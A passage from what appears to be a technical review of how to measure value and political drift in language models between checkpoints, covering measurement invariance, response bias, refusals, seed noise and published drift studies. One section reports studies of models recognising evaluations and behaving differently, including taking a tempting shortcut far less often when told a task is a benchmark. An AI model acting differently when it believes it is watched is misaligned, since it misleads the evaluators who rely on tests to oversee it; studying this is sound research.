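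The correlation between the old and new profiles is the wrong statistic for finding such a shift. Suppose the shares of the ten values have a standard deviation of 8 points, and training raises one of them by 3 points. The correlation would typically still be about 0.99. If training instead doubled every share's distance from the average, the correlation would be exactly 1. Evaluators should compare each value's share before and after training, with its standard error.

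Rewording the instructions changed the dilemma scores by 2.5% of their average and the scores on a 40-item values questionnaire by 9.3%. The dilemma scores average over 15,000 questions, which removes some of the wording noise, so their greater stability may not come from making the model choose. This comparison also doesn't measure how far each score would move if the model's values changed. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 in models and 0.4 in people, so they may be measuring different things.

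### Do choice tasks detect change better than surveys?

So far there is no good evidence that making a model choose between options helps tell real changes in its values from measurement noise. Choice tasks avoid some of the response habits that distort ratings, and they can reveal a preference where the model would otherwise give a neutral answer. But forcing a choice can exaggerate weak preferences, and the format of the task still has some effect on the answers. *GYROval* describes conflicting evidence on whether forced choice makes models' apparent values stronger or weaker.

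Training can change what a choice task measures. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had successive checkpoints of two open model families choose between short stories. After post-training, the choices depended more on the stories' order and length. When asked which text was more creative, the post-trained models no longer reliably preferred a story to the same story with its words scrambled. Evaluators can catch this kind of failure by including a few pairs with an obvious answer.

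Choices might be more informative if they had consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models chose between a tedious task and one twice as long, and then had to do the one they chose. However, this method can only test preferences between things a model can do on the spot.

To compare a survey with a choice task fairly, researchers would use both to test the same values in the same two checkpoints, with the same computing budget for each method. They would need to know how much the values had really changed, for example by training several versions on increasing amounts of data that favour one value, and to test an unchanged checkpoint twice to measure false alarms. Then they could compare how often each method detects the change at the same false-alarm rate.

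The strength of the evidence for a change depends on the size of the measured shift relative to its standard error. If the survey score rises by 4 points with a standard error of 2, and the choice rate rises by 10 points with a standard error of 6, the survey provides stronger evidence because its shift is 2 standard errors, compared with about 1.7 for the choice rate.

Researchers should also link the two methods' results item by item. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) studied people who chose between gambles and also stated what gambles were worth to them. They show that the two methods can give different overall results even when preferences are stable, because the methods have different noise. In one dataset, they could rule out stable preferences from overall shares in only 12% of experiments. When they linked each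 person's choices and valuations and assumed normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of the groups they analysed.

None of these studies compares a survey with a choice task on the same pair of checkpoints. *Population Fidelity* (2026) comes closer than most, because it measured the effects of fine-tuning using two ways of obtaining answers to the same survey. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 38 of 48 comparisons, or 35 of 41 after excluding those in which either method showed no change.

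## When the way of answering changes and the values do not

When training changes how a model answers but not what it favours, collecting more data makes an evaluator more likely to mistake the change for value drift. Suppose a new way of answering adds three points to a score while the model's values stay the same. With a standard error of three points, the difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level 17% of the time. If the evaluator collects enough data to cut the standard error to one point, that rises to 85%.

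### What has to stay the same

Measurement invariance, the condition that scores relate to values in the same way at both checkpoints, has several levels. Psychologists usually write the score on item $j$ as

$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j\,\eta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of the value, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the item's score changes per unit of $\eta$, the intercept $\nu_j$ is the item's score when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_j$ is chance error.

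| Level | What stays the same | How it could fail between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which value | A question about border controls reflects views on immigration at first, and respect for the law later |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The new checkpoint uses the ends of the scale more, so the same difference in support gives a larger difference in scores |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The new checkpoint agrees more with every statement |

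Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. If only the loadings stay the same, the change in an item's average is $\lambda_j\,\Delta\eta + \Delta\nu_j$, and we can't separate the two terms using that item alone.

Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager drew a related distinction in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), a paper on programmes meant to change organisations. They called a real change on a stable scale alpha change, a recalibration of the scale beta change, and a redefinition of the concept gamma change. Suppose a model's rating of the importance of privacy rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. In an alpha change, the model would now give up more of something else to protect privacy. In a beta change, it now gives an 8 to the same level of importance it used to rate a 6. In a gamma change, the model used to take "privacy" to mean keeping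 secrets from the neighbours and now includes protection from state surveillance, so the two ratings measure different things. A redefinition may matter to users as much as a real change, but it would be wrong to report it as a two-point rise in the importance of privacy.

Psychologists test for invariance with factor analysis, which estimates loadings and intercepts from differences between hundreds of respondents. But a checkpoint is more like one respondent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* leaves out factor analysis because it is unclear what a sample of language models would be. Replicates don't solve the problem, since they differ only by chance.

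Surveys of people often fail these tests too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that value scores from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. According to *GYROval*, some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding for comparisons between countries, while others have shown that violations distort the conclusions. An evaluator tracking drift needs a limit on how far the way of answering could have moved the score, rather than perfect invariance. If support rose by ten points and the checks below rule out an artefact of more than two points, most of the rise is real.

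### When a model learns the number instead of the answer

Liu and colleagues trained small models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the proportion from each group. The training questions always had numbered options. In tests with the same format, the models' answers agreed more with Democrats when the training data contained more Democratic answers. The researchers then asked the same models the same questions in four other templates.

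| Change to the template | Effect on the agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Opening with "Which statement is closer to your own view?" or "There is no right answer here" | Similar trend; the range of scores across training mixtures changed by at most 0.15 |
| Letters instead of numbers | The range shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning alone, and by 0.31 to 0.60 on other training paths |
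| Options in reverse order, with the numbers still counting up | In most cases the trend reversed |

With the options reversed, then, training on more Democratic answers usually made a model look more Republican. Suppose that, on questions with two options, a share $q$ of a model's answers follow the number it learned for the question and the rest follow the content. Reversing the options turns every answer that follows the number into the other group's answer, which multiplies the slope of the trend by $1-2q$. The slope becomes negative only if $q$ is above one half, so most of the apparent preference in those models was tied to the option's number or its place in the list. This test can't separate those two effects.

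These models had an unusually good chance to learn the numbers because they trained on rewordings of the same questions in the same format. The effect should be weaker on a probe that shares nothing with the training data. A developer who trains on multiple-choice data should therefore test in a format the training didn't use.

Instruction-tuned models without this opinion training were also unstable. For each template, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a model's answer differed from its answer under another template. These rates ranged from 28% to 51% and were highest for the reversed template in all three models. The published averages imply that answers still differed on about 26%, 33% and 35% of the questions in the three models when only the other four templates are compared with one another.

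### Agreement with any statement

Reversed items, where agreement counts as opposition, let an evaluator measure a model's tendency to agree with any statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat an answer as the sum of a trait $\theta$, a response bias $b$ and noise. On a scale with midpoint $m$, the average answer is $F = \theta + b$ on ordinary items and $R = 2m - \theta + b$ on reversed ones. Solving the two equations gives

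$$\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model rates its agreement from 1 to 5 with statements for and against immigration.

| | Average on statements for | Average on statements against | Support ($\theta$) | Response bias ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| New checkpoint | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

A probe containing only pro-immigration statements would show a rise of half a point, even though support hasn't changed. Reversing a few items removes only part of this bias. If a share $p_r$ of the items are reversed and the evaluator flips their scores before averaging, the average is $\theta + (1-2p_r)\,b$. With one reversed item in five, 60% of the bias remains.

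Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and compared their answers with those of almost 21,000 people. People who agreed with statements such as "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool". Models that rated one kind of statement highly tended to rate the other highly too, and five models gave the same number for every item. Depending on the trait, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

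Those percentages depend on how much the models' traits differ. If post-training gives most models a similar personality, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. The true differences between neighbouring checkpoints are probably smaller still, so a small change in response bias could easily exceed the change in values.

Reversed items don't reveal a habit of picking the middle of the scale. If a new checkpoint answers 3 to a fifth of the items regardless of content, both averages move towards 3, and the estimated support moves a fifth of the way to neutral. Evaluators can check for this by comparing how often each checkpoint picks the midpoint.

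### Control items with no value content

Questions unrelated to values can isolate a change in response style. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used classification questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. When GPT-4o chose between two labels in English, it picked the second label 37% of the time. When the question became "Is this clause valid?", it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time.

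The published counts don't support Braun's conclusion that models lean towards "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. A model that goes by content should answer "no" to exactly one of the two questions "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of its answers should be "no". GPT-4o answered "no" 51% of the time, and the other four models did so between 35% and 40% of the time. These four leaned towards "yes", or had trouble with the word "disagree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", so evaluators have to measure the leaning at each checkpoint.

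Control items also reveal changes in instruction-following. Suppose a model supports a policy in 80% of the answers where it follows the format, but 30% of the old checkpoint's answers are effectively random picks between two options. Measured support is then $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$. If training cuts the random share to 5%, measured support rises to 0.785 with no change in values. Easy questions in the same format, such as which of two numbers is larger, would show the improvement because their error rate would fall from 15% to 2.5%.

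Changes in how a model answers are hard to avoid in post-training. Liu and colleagues began every training path with supervised fine-tuning because a base model first has to learn to give an option number where the answer belongs. After opinion training, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, rose in some models and fell in others.

Longer answers cause a similar problem when the score depends on whether a reply mentions a value at all. If each sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning fairness, a five-sentence reply mentions it 41% of the time and a ten-sentence reply 65% of the time. Evaluators can score a fixed length of text, or check whether mentions of unrelated values also increased. Length and style can also change a grader's error rates, as described earlier.

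### Refusals and neutral answers

Suppose an old checkpoint supports a policy on 50 of 100 items. The new checkpoint declines to answer 20 items, including 18 on which the old one supported the policy, and gives the same answers as the old one on the other 80.

| How the evaluator treats the refusals | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as not supporting | 50% | 32% | −18 points |
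| Leave them out of the new score | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Compare only items that both checkpoints answered | 40% | 40% | 0 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* analyzes only the questions that all its models answered and reports refusals separately. This keeps a change in refusals from looking like a change in position, but it doesn't show which way the new checkpoint leans on the 20 items it refused. If it had to answer them, its overall support could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately, as with neutral answers in choice tasks.

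There are good reasons not to call the 18-point fall an artefact. Users who used to receive an argument for the policy now receive a refusal. If this continues after release, it affects them regardless of what the model would say under pressure. Bhatia and colleagues count neutrality as a stance alongside support and opposition, so by their definition a lasting move towards neutrality is value drift. The model in this example also refuses mostly when it would have supported the policy, so it treats the two sides differently even if it never argues against the policy.

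This argument is convincing when the refusals also appear in ordinary conversations. Unlike a preference for the second option, a habit of declining affects users who ask open questions in their own words. The change then belongs in the results, described as "declines more often to support the policy" rather than "has turned against it". Refusals that appear only when the prompt requires a single letter are weak evidence of what users will experience.

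### When a model recognises a test

People often give more respectable answers when they know someone is assessing them, and models may do something similar. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions. These higher scores could reflect better values or a better grasp of which answers a tester wants.

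This matters for drift because recognition of tests can change quickly between versions. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), but this doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result.

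*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) measured the effect on a task that reveals values indirectly. A user asks for an accurate estimate, for example of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version of the prompt reverses the condition. Most models gave higher estimates when a high number would help the good cause, which shows that the donation influenced them.

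The researchers then added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of a test of the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost every model they tried, nearly disappearing in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing slightly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who saw such a fall between two checkpoints might conclude that the newer one's preference for good causes had weakened, when it had only become better at detecting tests. The size of this error is uncertain, because a model may react differently when it infers that it is being tested than when it is told so. A few models often raised the possibility of a test unprompted, and Betley and colleagues found only somewhat less bias in the runs where the models did so.

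A model's behaviour may depend more on what it takes a test to be about than on whether it recognises the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into warnings or restrictions while working on long tasks. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective changed success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one moved them in the opposite direction. This could explain the larger effect in the donation task, where a model told that its behaviour is under test can easily guess the bet's purpose.

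Neighbouring versions may also react differently to the same information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment, which the author calls very tentative, that gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut.

| | Fable 5.1 took the shortcut | Fable 5.2 took the shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
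| Prompt described the task as part of a benchmark | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

The newer version cheated less whether or not the prompt mentioned a benchmark, but the improvement looked twice as large when it did. Giving both checkpoints the same prompt doesn't remove this artefact. Evaluators can run part of a probe with and without a notice that mentions a benchmark, and treat the gap between the two results as a measure of how much recognising a test could affect them.

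### Anchor items and patterns across items

An anchor item is one whose answer the training round should not have changed. If a round used data about immigration, for example, items about animal welfare or urban planning could serve as anchors, provided they have the same format and direction as the immigration items. Their starting scores also need to be far enough from 0% and 100% to move either way. If support on the immigration items rises by 8 points and the anchors rise by 6, only 2 points are specific to immigration. But if each change has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8, so the remaining 2 points could be chance.

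Training on one topic can shift values in general, including those the anchors measure. Subtracting the change in the anchor scores would then remove part of a real change. Using anchors from several unrelated topics helps, because a similar rise on all of them is more likely to come from the way of answering than from a change in values.

The pattern of change across values is another check. Schwartz's theory, which many value questionnaires follow, arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism usually go together, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, conflict. If all ten ratings rise between two checkpoints, it is more likely that the model has changed how it uses the scale. If benevolence and universalism rise while power and achievement fall, a real shift is more plausible, though training a model to give admirable answers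 could produce the same pattern.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) used correlations between values to compare three kinds of probe on 17 models. Its own method, which measures values in what a model writes, matched the theoretical structure better than self-report questionnaires did. But with only 17 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.25. Two checkpoints can't provide such correlations, though a long series of checkpoints from several training runs might.

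If a model's ratings, choices and free-text answers all show the same change, most response habits can't explain it. But if the model recognizes that it is being tested, that could affect its answers to every kind of probe at once. The strongest check is therefore to compare those answers with its behavior on tasks that don't look like tests.

### Whether test scores predict behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* made that comparison for sexism, racism and morality. The researchers gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each topic, then looked for the same tendencies in practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

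The questionnaires looked fairly good on conventional checks. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. Reversing the answer options changed their answers much more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale. Scores on different questionnaires correlated in the expected directions, at 0.47 between sexism and racism and −0.37 between concern for fairness and hostile sexism. A general tendency to agree wouldn't produce that negative correlation. But with 17 models, even 0.47 is not quite distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

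Questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour in practical tasks. Correlations between the two were weakly positive or negative, and for sexism and racism, the models with the lowest questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described women in reference letters with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models often scored lower on the racism questionnaire but showed more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

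The tasks are imperfect measures too. Counting stereotyped words in letters measures only one form of sexism, and someone could score low on a questionnaire about hostility towards women and still use those words. With so few models, the correlations are imprecise. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't directly show whether a change in one model's score predicts a change in its behaviour.

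The researchers suggest that asking a model directly whether it accepts a prejudiced statement, as a questionnaire does, triggers safety training that the practical tasks don't. A round that strengthens this training could therefore lower a checkpoint's racism score while its housing recommendations stay the same or get worse. Running the housing task on the checkpoints from before and after that round, with the user's race as the only difference between paired prompts, would show whether the improvement extends beyond the questionnaire.

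## How large measured drift has been compared with the noise

Published changes in models' values range from a hundredth of the measurement scale to nearly all of it. Most studies reduce only one kind of noise, usually the random sampling of answers. To judge a reported change, a reader has to work out which kinds of noise the study reduced and how large the rest could be.

### Fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca

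Bhatia and colleagues followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through post-training. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for a research dataset.

They fine-tuned each base model on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. In Llama-3 3B, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca changed it by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

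The earlier worked example, with 50 items in one wording, had a 95% margin of 0.070, or 0.120 after allowing for the choice of wording. Those figures depend on assumed inputs, but we can calculate an upper limit without them. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the average over 50 independent questions has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/50} = 0.071$. If questions that score high at one checkpoint don't tend to score low at the other, the difference between checkpoints has a standard error of at most 0.10 and a margin of at most 0.20. The rise of 0.38 is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of questions or the sampling of answers.

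Part of the rise could still come from a base model learning to answer questions at all. The rise was complete after about 9% of the training steps, around the first saved checkpoint. But the model trained on Alpaca also learned to answer questions, and its neutrality barely changed. Comparing the two fine-tuned models removes the effects common to both kinds of training and leaves a difference of 0.37.

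The datasets' content explains this difference well. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. Much of the rise in neutrality may therefore be a learned habit of declining to take a side, which counts as drift under the researchers' definition but doesn't mean the model's position on immigration has changed.

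Grading errors are also too small to explain the rise. Two of the researchers checked 100 graded answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. If GPT-4o got 8% of answers wrong at both checkpoints, and every error exaggerated the change, the errors would add 0.16 to the measured rise.

Bhatia and colleagues don't report repeating any training run with a new seed. For chance to explain a rise of 0.38, scores would have to vary across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.19, which would be unusually large. Models trained on WildChat were also consistently more neutral than those trained on Alpaca across topics and base models. The claim about the recipe is therefore fairly safe without repeated runs, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

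### Are the shifts from preference optimisation really minimal?

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that this caused minimal or no drift. They compared three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model and penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the pairs of answers. SimPO does too, but it doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

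The table gives the largest change in the probability of any stance (support, neutral or oppose) for the three topics in the main results.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Eight of these nine changes exceed the margin of 0.070, and four exceed 0.120. The smaller margin is probably more accurate, because the questions don't share an instruction whose wording could shift all the answers together. SimPO's change of 0.27 on climate change exceeds even the upper limit of 0.20 and is nearly twice the rise of 0.15 on immigration that the researchers present as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

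The changes were also consistent in direction. In all nine cases, the probability of a neutral answer fell, by an average of 0.13, and the probability of support rose. The nine cases come from only three training runs, and each run could have made the model more direct on every topic. Still, independent errors on each question would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. "Minimal" fairly describes some of these changes, but not the table as a whole.

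A further experiment shows that the probe can detect large, deliberate changes. Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the training data, one with the supportive answers marked as preferred and one with the opposing answers marked as preferred. The probability that Llama-3 3B supported abortion rose by 0.84 after DPO on the first version, and the probability that it opposed abortion rose by 0.90 after DPO on the second.

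Reversing the labels is a good control for changes in how a model answers. Both versions contain the same texts, so any effect they share, such as longer answers or fewer refusals, can't explain why the models moved in opposite directions. PPO barely moved the same model's support for immigration with either set of labels (by 0.00 and −0.02), probably because it penalizes moving away from the starting point.

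The appendix figures need more caution. For models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, the appendix lists the same 198 changes, to two decimal places, for both Llama-3 3B and Qwen-3 4B. Two different models wouldn't match on every topic, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Opinion mixtures against the spread between seeds

Liu and colleagues did measure the variation between training runs. Their experiment with the survey answers of opposing groups, described earlier, used 11 training sets across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The two groups' majority answers differed on every question. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) or both.

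If a model gives group 1's majority answer to $n_1$ questions and group 2's to $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model agrees equally often with both groups. Across the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had only supervised fine-tuning, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Training amplified modest imbalances in the data. The score was 0.26 when 40% of the answers were Democratic and 0.72 when 60% were.

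Liu and colleagues repeated all the runs on party opinions with two more seeds to measure seed noise. They calculated the standard deviation across the three seeds for each mixture, then combined the 11 results into one figure for each model and path. These figures ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. For Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 0.042, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of $0.042\sqrt{2} = 0.059$. The difference of 0.46 between the 40% and 60% mixtures is nearly eight times that.

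Seed noise matters more when comparing training methods. In the noisiest case, OLMo-2 7B after fine-tuning, GRPO and then DPO, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.076. If a developer ran two recipes this noisy once each, their scores could differ by 0.2 by chance. Adding only DPO to fine-tuning gave standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.023, while adding only GRPO gave 0.064 in two of the three models. GRPO trains on answers that the model samples during training, which adds another source of randomness. A standard deviation measured for one training method may therefore be much too small for another.

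The repeated runs all used the same training examples, so their spread doesn't include the effect of choosing different ones. It also leaves out the effect of changing the format, even though reversing the options usually reversed the trend, as described earlier. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Liu and colleagues later picked pairs of Llama models that favoured opposite groups. The paired models' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 points out of 100 on questions that the training data had covered in different wording, but by only 29.2 points on questions it had not covered. An evaluator who tested only the covered questions would greatly overestimate the general shift.

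### How a consistent direction can reveal a small effect

Liu and colleagues used these pairs as teachers to test whether opinions can pass to another model through training data that contains no opinion questions. This matters for repeated post-training. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, knowledge or mathematics, and smaller student models trained on its answers. The researchers took the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured group 1 and subtracted the score of the student whose teacher favoured group 2. A positive difference means the students' opinions differ in the same direction as their teachers'.

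| Student | Average gap on covered questions | Average gap on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

A single pair of students could not have shown gaps this small. If a student's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the gap between two students has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2} = 5.7$ points. A true gap of 3.6 points would then appear negative in about a quarter of such pairs.

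But the experiment included many pairs, and averaging over them partly cancels random errors while preserving any consistent effect. With three kinds of opinion, five training paths for the teachers and three sets of questions, there were 45 gaps for each student model. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of $5.7/\sqrt{45} = 0.84$ points. Llama's average of 3.6 points is more than four standard errors from zero, but Qwen's 1.5 points is less than two.

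The average gap was positive for every teacher path, kind of opinion, set of questions and student model. These results are not fully independent, because they group the same 135 gaps in different ways, and those gaps come from only 15 pairs of teachers. In the worst case, all nine gaps from each pair share the same error, and the standard error of the overall average is about 1.5 points. The average on covered questions, 3.6 points, would still be about 2.4 standard errors from zero.

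The seed spread of 4 points comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured it in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained directly on party opinions. The students have 1 to 3 billion parameters and trained on ordinary tasks, so their spread may be different. Even if it were 10 points, the standard error over 135 independent gaps would be 1.2 points, and the overall average would still be nearly three standard errors from zero. Researchers could measure the noise directly by training two students on the same teacher's answers with different seeds and comparing the results.

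A consistent direction doesn't rule out a bias that affects every pair in the same way. In the religion data, group 1's majority answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered questions. Teachers that favoured group 1 also picked option 1 less often on the common-sense test, which has numbered options. A student could therefore learn to avoid the number 1 and seem to have picked up religious opinions. The gaps also appeared with lettered options and with written solutions to mathematics problems, so this habit can't explain all of the transfer. Without those two conditions, testing more pairs of students would have made the result look more certain but couldn't have ruled out the habit as its cause.

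### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

Outside researchers can usually test the released versions of a commercial model but not repeat its training, so they can't tell which part of the training caused a difference between versions.

*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024) tested two dated versions of ChatGPT's models 100 times each on the Political Compass questionnaire, whose two scales run from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

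| Scale | GPT-3.5 average (standard deviation) | GPT-4 average (standard deviation) | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | −6.59 (0.78) | −5.40 (0.43) | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Social | −6.07 (0.73) | −4.73 (0.34) | 1.34 | 0.08 |

The changes are 13 and 17 times their standard errors, so random sampling can't explain them. Yet Weber and colleagues call the difference negligible. Both can be true because, with 100 repetitions, a change of about one unit on a 20-unit scale is easy to detect whether or not it matters.

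GPT-4 may also have been expressing similar opinions less forcefully. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" in only 3% of its answers, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5, while both models agreed with the statements, strongly or not, about 37% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide because they seem to include runs in which the models played an assigned political role. The two scores also moved towards zero by similar proportions, 18% and 22%, as expected if GPT-4 was simply less emphatic. Scoring each answer only as agreement or disagreement would show how much of the shift remains without the difference in emphasis.

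Repeating a questionnaire also doesn't reduce errors that come from its wording or language. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out that research on ideological drift typically assumes that the language of the test doesn't matter. In their other study, described earlier, switching from English to Spanish moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 2.1 units, more than the 1.19-unit difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

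*Turning right?* (2025), by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, used many more repetitions. According to Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, the researchers ran the 62 Political Compass statements more than 3,000 times and found a significant rightward tilt over time in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the models remained on the libertarian left. If scores varied as much as Weber and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, a difference of only 0.07 units would be significant with 1,000 runs of each version. Using many repetitions therefore does little to show whether a shift is large, or whether it would also appear with different statements.

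The researchers suggest that changes in training data, interactions with users or model updates could explain the rightward shift. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* quotes their warning that they could not easily isolate all the outside influences.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, address some of these problems. They specify each model by a dated identifier, so an unannounced update can't change it partway through the test, and they use several prompts instead of one. Across 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the newer models appeared less left-leaning but still showed personality profiles typical of progressives.

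Aksoy and colleagues use several prompts, which reduces the error from wording, and test how much the results depend on the instructions that assign the model a role. These steps don't show whether the newer models hold different positions or express the same ones more mildly, so the distribution of answers needs the same check as in the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Following chatbots from week to week

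Testing a model repeatedly over time shows how much its scores vary between tests of the same version, without a known update. A single comparison of versions does not provide this measure of noise.

*Changing Tunes*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week, the researchers asked the models 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real changes in regulation. The answers were mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, more on some topics and in some models than in others. The shifts often coincided with new model versions.

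That timing helps distinguish a change in the model from sampling noise. Random sampling would produce shifts in any week, while a change in the model should produce a lasting shift that starts at its release. The weekly repeats average out much of the sampling noise, but not the error from the choice of questions, which stayed the same. News about the regulations could also change the right answer to a question without changing what the model favours.

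*Changing Tunes* also reports that the models hedged more over time, which alone could look like a move to the right. Suppose 15% of a model's answers lean left, 5% lean right and the rest are neutral. Scoring these answers −1, 1 and 0 gives an average of −0.10. If more hedging turns a third of the answers on each side neutral, the average rises to −0.07. The model now seems further right even though it gives fewer right-leaning answers.

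Daily tests give a clearer idea of how much of the apparent drift is noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings of the same items on different days in the weeks before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The researchers measured drift as the average absolute difference between a model's ratings on two days. For presidential actions, this difference was between 0.46 and 0.62 points after 25 days for Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus. Most of it appeared within one day, and for most of the models it grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points from day 1 to day 25.

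The underlying ratings may have moved by more than this growth of 0.06 to 0.14 points, because random and lasting differences don't simply add up. For example, if random variation follows a normal distribution and produces an average difference of 0.45 points, lasting shifts would need a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across items to raise that average to 0.55. The measure also ignores direction, so shifts to the left and right on different items increase it equally. It can show that a model's answers have changed, but not that the model has moved towards one party.

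Mistral's ratings changed more than those of the other models. Its drift on presidential actions rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of one mid-month change to its system. Averaging the whole month would have obscured that rise, and testing only at the beginning and end would not have shown when it happened. The researchers warn that the approaching elections may have increased drift in general.

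### Training on a model's own biographies

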